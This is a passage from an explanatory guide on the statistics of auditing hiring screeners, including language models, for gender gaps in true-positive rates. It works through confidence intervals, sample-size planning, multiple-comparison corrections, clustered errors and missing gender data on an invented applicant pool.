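The gap of −15 points depends only on the 300 qualified applicants in the invented pool of 1,000, because the other 700 don't count towards either TPR. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) make the same point in *KAISEN* about auditing medical risk models, where the sample size that matters is the number of positive cases in the smaller group. If an employer audits 3,000 CVs, 1,000 of them from women, and 4% of the women meet the standard, it has only 40 qualified women to study.

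### The margin of error

Each TPR is a proportion, so the usual standard error for a difference between two proportions applies. With *n* for the number of qualified people of each gender:

standard error = √[TPR of women × (1 − TPR of women) / *n* of women + TPR of men × (1 − TPR of men) / *n* of men]

For the invented pool, the standard error is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.058, or 5.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −26 to −4 points. The screener very probably passes qualified women less often, but the true gap could be quite small or much larger than 15 points. If the audit of 3,000 CVs found the same two rates among 40 qualified women and 80 qualified men, the interval would run from −33 to +3 points and would not rule out a gap of zero.

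Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, the qualified women. Adding 100 more of them would reduce the standard error to 4.6 points, while adding any number of qualified men would not bring it below 4.9.

The interval describes a larger population than the people tested. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a language-model test as a sample from an unseen "super-population" of questions. The equivalent here is every qualified person who might apply to the employer. For these 300 people alone, the gap is exactly −15 points. Such intervals also treat the screener as fixed. Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2026), in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, point out that this leaves out uncertainty from the model's training data. An employer that retrains its screener every month therefore can't assume that the next version's gap will fall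 in the same range.

The formula is unreliable for very small groups and for rates close to 0 or 100%. If ten out of ten qualified women pass, it gives their TPR a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that an eleventh would be certain to pass. For the same ten women, the Wilson interval, which Yashwant and colleagues use for some of their rates, runs from 72% to 100%.

The formula also assumes that the tester knows which rejected candidates are qualified. Suppose the employer in the invented pool interviews only 30 of the 300 women it rejected and finds four qualified. Scaling up gives the correct total of 40 false negatives, but the Wilson interval for four out of 30 corresponds to a total of about 16 to 89. The women's TPR could then be between 40% and 79%.

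### Planning the sample

A tester can work out beforehand how many qualified people a test needs. The significance level is the risk of reporting a gap when there is none, and power is the chance of detecting a gap of a given size. For a 5% level, 80% power and equal numbers of women and men:

*n* of each gender = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [TPR of women × (1 − TPR of women) + TPR of men × (1 − TPR of men)] / gap²

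Distinguishing a true-positive rate of 70% from one of 75% takes 2.80² × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.05², or about 1,250 qualified people of each gender. The last column of the table assumes that a quarter of the women who apply are qualified, as in the invented pool.

| Women's TPR | Men's TPR | Qualified people needed of each gender | Women applicants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 150 | 600 |
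| 65% | 75% | 330 | 1,320 |
| 70% | 75% | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| 73% | 75% | 7,550 | 30,200 |

Measuring a gap precisely takes far more people than detecting it. Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, simulated two groups with TPRs of 95% and 90%. The smaller group made up 20% of the data, and 20% of each group were positive cases. A tester would need at least 96,000 labelled records for a 95% chance of estimating the gap at between 4 and 6 percentage points. About 3,840 of those records would be positive cases from the smaller group.

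Small samples also exaggerate the gaps they detect. If the true TPRs in the invented pool were 70% and 75%, a sample of 100 qualified women and 200 qualified men would produce a significant result only about 15% of the time. A significant estimate would have to be at least 11 points, more than twice the true gap, and in 18% of samples the estimate would have the wrong sign. When Ji and colleagues drew 50 to 200 labelled records from real datasets, many estimates were two or three times too large, and a fairly large share had the wrong sign.

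A result that isn't significant may mean very little, and the interval shows how large a bias could still exist. Chen and Xiao obtained both an informative and an uninformative null result in their CV audit. The CV scores limited any common effect of ethnic background to less than 0.13 points out of 100. But when they counted how often each candidate got the top score, the intervals were too wide to distinguish a faint bias from noise.

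A tester who can't label more applicants can use unlabelled ones if the screener gives scores. Ji and colleagues use the labelled people to estimate, separately for each group, how likely someone with a given score is to be a positive case, then apply those estimates to everyone else. This reduced their error considerably, but it relies on the labelled people being a random sample of the pool, so a tester who labels only people the screener passed can't use it safely.

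### A simulation of chance alone

In 1978, Mary Lewis of the US Federal Aviation Administration measured how unfair a fair test can look by chance in *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*. She generated 100 samples of 1,000 people with test and performance scores, and randomly assigned 100 people in each sample to a "minority" and 900 to a "majority". Both groups came from the same population, so any difference between them was due to chance. She examined 18 combinations of selection rate, success rate and correlation between test and performance.

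Lewis compared the TPR, precision and Thorndike's ratio across the groups. The ratio of the majority's TPR to the minority's averaged 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.06, but it ranged from 0.86 to 1.20. A ratio of 1.20 could mean TPRs of 80% and 67%, which would look like serious bias. The other two indices varied about as much, and Lewis found no compelling statistical reason to prefer any of the three.

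Chance differences would often be larger in hiring. Between 60% and 80% of Lewis's simulated people were successful, so her minority groups of 100 contained roughly 60 to 80 successful people. At the invented pool's base rate for women, a group of 100 would contain 25 qualified women, and the ratio would vary by about two thirds more.

### Summaries over many jobs

A screener's gaps across jobs can be summarised by their average absolute size, their root mean square or the largest gap in either direction. Chance inflates all three, because none of them can be negative. Suppose an employer tests the screener on 20 jobs, each with 25 qualified women and 25 qualified men, and the true TPR is 70% for both groups in every job. The standard error of the gap in each job is 13 points.

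| Summary of the 20 gaps | True value | Typical measured value |
|---|---|---|
| **Mean** | 0 | Within about 3 points of 0 |
| **Mean absolute gap** | 0 | 10 points |
| **Root mean square** | 0 | 13 points |
| **Largest gap** | 0 | 28 points |

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in every summary they examined. The overestimate grew as they divided 5,000 simulated people among more groups. A screener tested on 100 jobs can therefore look less fair than an equally fair one tested on ten jobs with the same total number of candidates.

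For squared measures, the tester corrects the estimate by subtracting the average squared standard error from the measured mean square, which on average exceeds the true mean square by that amount. If the 20 jobs had a root mean square of 16 points, the corrected figure would be √(16² − 13²), or about 9 points. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the estimate is zero.

Testers often use a bootstrap to put an interval around the corrected figure. A bootstrap resamples the data many times and recalculates the figure each time, which adds a second layer of chance variation to the one already in the data. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true performance and found that ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value, even when they subtracted the first layer. When they subtracted both layers, more than 99% of the intervals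 contained it. In census income data, the ordinary intervals indicated clear differences in TPR between racial groups and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero.

The largest gap has no such simple correction, but a tester can shuffle the gender labels among the qualified people within each job, recalculate the largest gap, and repeat this a thousand times. If the shuffled data often produce a gap as large as the observed one, the observed gap is weak evidence of bias. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan use a similar test for equalized odds.

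Testing each job separately also raises the risk of false alarms. With 20 jobs, no true gaps and a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% here. Telling a true-positive rate of 70% from one of 75% then takes about 2,400 qualified candidates of each gender per job, up from 1,250. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict because it allows some false alarms and limits their expected share of the flagged results. Yashwant and colleagues applied it to as many as 90 results. Three of their nine comparisons of shortlist retention were significant before the correction, and none were after it.

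When most of the gaps have the same sign, testing their mean first is better. In the 20-job example, the standard error of the mean is 2.9 points, so a consistent gap of −8 points would usually show clearly in the mean but in few of the individual jobs.

### Repeated CVs and changeable answers

A synthetic audit can produce thousands of decisions from a few CVs. Suppose a tester runs 100 qualified CVs under ten women's names each. The 1,000 decisions are not independent, because a strong CV tends to pass under all ten names. If decisions on the same CV have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the estimated true-positive rate is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2 times what the formula for independent decisions gives. The 1,000 decisions then give about as precise an estimate as 120 separate CVs would.

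Clustered standard errors allow for this. Miller found that they were three times as large as simple standard errors on a reading test that asked several questions about each passage. The correction doesn't always matter. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used four pairs of profiles for each advertisement, and its conclusions were the same after the correction. Having too few clusters can also limit how reliable an estimate is. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) found that rewording CVs without changing the candidates' competence reversed a large fraction of models' decisions, but it describes its intervals by occupation as pilot-scale evidence because they rest on 17 clusters.

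Name-swap tests gain precision because they compare each CV with itself under a different name. The gap of −1.9 points for GPT-3.5-turbo has an interval of only −2.1 to −1.7. A TPR gap in a real pool doesn't gain this precision, because a tester can't pair the women's CVs with the men's.

Language models also add random variation between runs. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for analysing model tests, warns that one model's results can differ between two tests by more than the reported gap between two models. If the tester runs each CV once, the usual standard error already includes this randomness. Running each CV several times and averaging its results reduces the randomness, but the extra runs don't count as extra candidates. In Miller's example, where the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, two runs per question cut the variance by a third and four cut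 it by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two thirds.

Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Miller advises against lowering it just to reduce noise, because this can change the model's behaviour. An audit should use the same temperature as the employer.

Hardware and number formats can also affect an audit's result. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept models, records and cutoffs fixed and changed how computers carried out the calculations. Small changes in arithmetic flipped few decisions, but running one model in a compressed format made it select 54% of people instead of 45%. At the original cutoffs, a changed setup altered a pass-or-fail fairness verdict only where the sampling interval already contained the pass mark. None of their tasks was CV screening, but a borderline CV audit could be affected in the same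 way.

### Missing and inferred gender

Many applicants don't state their gender, and some screening tools guess it from names. In its *AI in recruitment outcomes report*, the ICO (2024) judged such guesses too inaccurate to monitor bias effectively, and noted that providers often made them without a lawful basis or the candidate's knowledge. It told these providers to collect accurate information instead.

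Random mistakes in labeling gender shrink the measured gap because they mix the groups. Suppose a tool mislabels the gender of 10% of the qualified women and 10% of the qualified men in the invented pool, regardless of who passed. The group labeled women then contains 90 women and 20 men and has a TPR of 63%. The group labeled men contains 180 men and 10 women and has a TPR of 74%. The measured gap is −11.5 points. Mistakes related to passing could widen or shrink the gap.

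Leaving out people with no recorded gender can also mislead. If 12 of the 40 qualified women whom the screener rejects had left the gender question blank, the recorded women's TPR would be 60/88, or 68%, and the gap would look like −7 points. The tester should at least compare the pass rate of qualified people who answered with that of those who didn't. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows how to define the TPR disparity when gender is recorded only in a separate dataset, though combining the data will often yield a range rather than a single figure.

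Non-binary applicants are usually left out before the calculation starts. A tool that sorts names into women's and men's can't represent them, and the standard definitions have only two groups. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) computes the TPR gap between "binary genders", and Rudoler and colleagues treat group membership as binary, "as is standard". Yashwant and colleagues' classifier allows only male and female values, and fills in a default when it can't return a valid one.

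Even when gender is recorded properly, a group may have too few qualified candidates for a reliable estimate. If ten of 1,000 applicants are non-binary, three of those are qualified and one of the three passes, the 95% Wilson interval for the group's true-positive rate runs from 6% to 79%. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a small group's results must be to count as evidence, and warns that a group of a few people may never reach that point. If 30% of qualified applicants are normally rejected, two qualified people would both be rejected by chance 9% of the time, so even two rejections out of two prove little. Combining several years' records can help if the screener and the standard stay the same. Otherwise the tester should say that the data can't show whether there is a disparity, which is more honest than dropping the group or reporting no disparity.

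### What a report should state

The tester should fix the groups, the tests and any pass mark before seeing the results, as both Zhang and Chu and Yashwant and colleagues recommend. Otherwise it is easy to choose the version that looks best. A reader then needs the following to judge a TPR gap:

- **Label:** who decided that a candidate was qualified, on what evidence, and how many applicants have no label.
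- **Job:** which vacancies the test covers, with a separate gap for each job and the method of combining them.
- **Screener and cutoff:** the version and settings, the cutoff or number of places, and how many times each CV was run.
- **Counts:** how many qualified women and men there were, and how many of each passed.
- **Interval:** the gap with its sign and 95% interval, any allowance for repeated CVs, and the number of gaps tested.
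- **Gender:** how the tester established it, how many qualified people have none recorded, how many of those passed, and what happened to non-binary applicants.

A report on the invented pool would state the main result as "At a cutoff of 60, the screen passed 60 of 100 qualified women and 150 of 200 qualified men, a gap of −15 percentage points (95% interval −26 to −4)."
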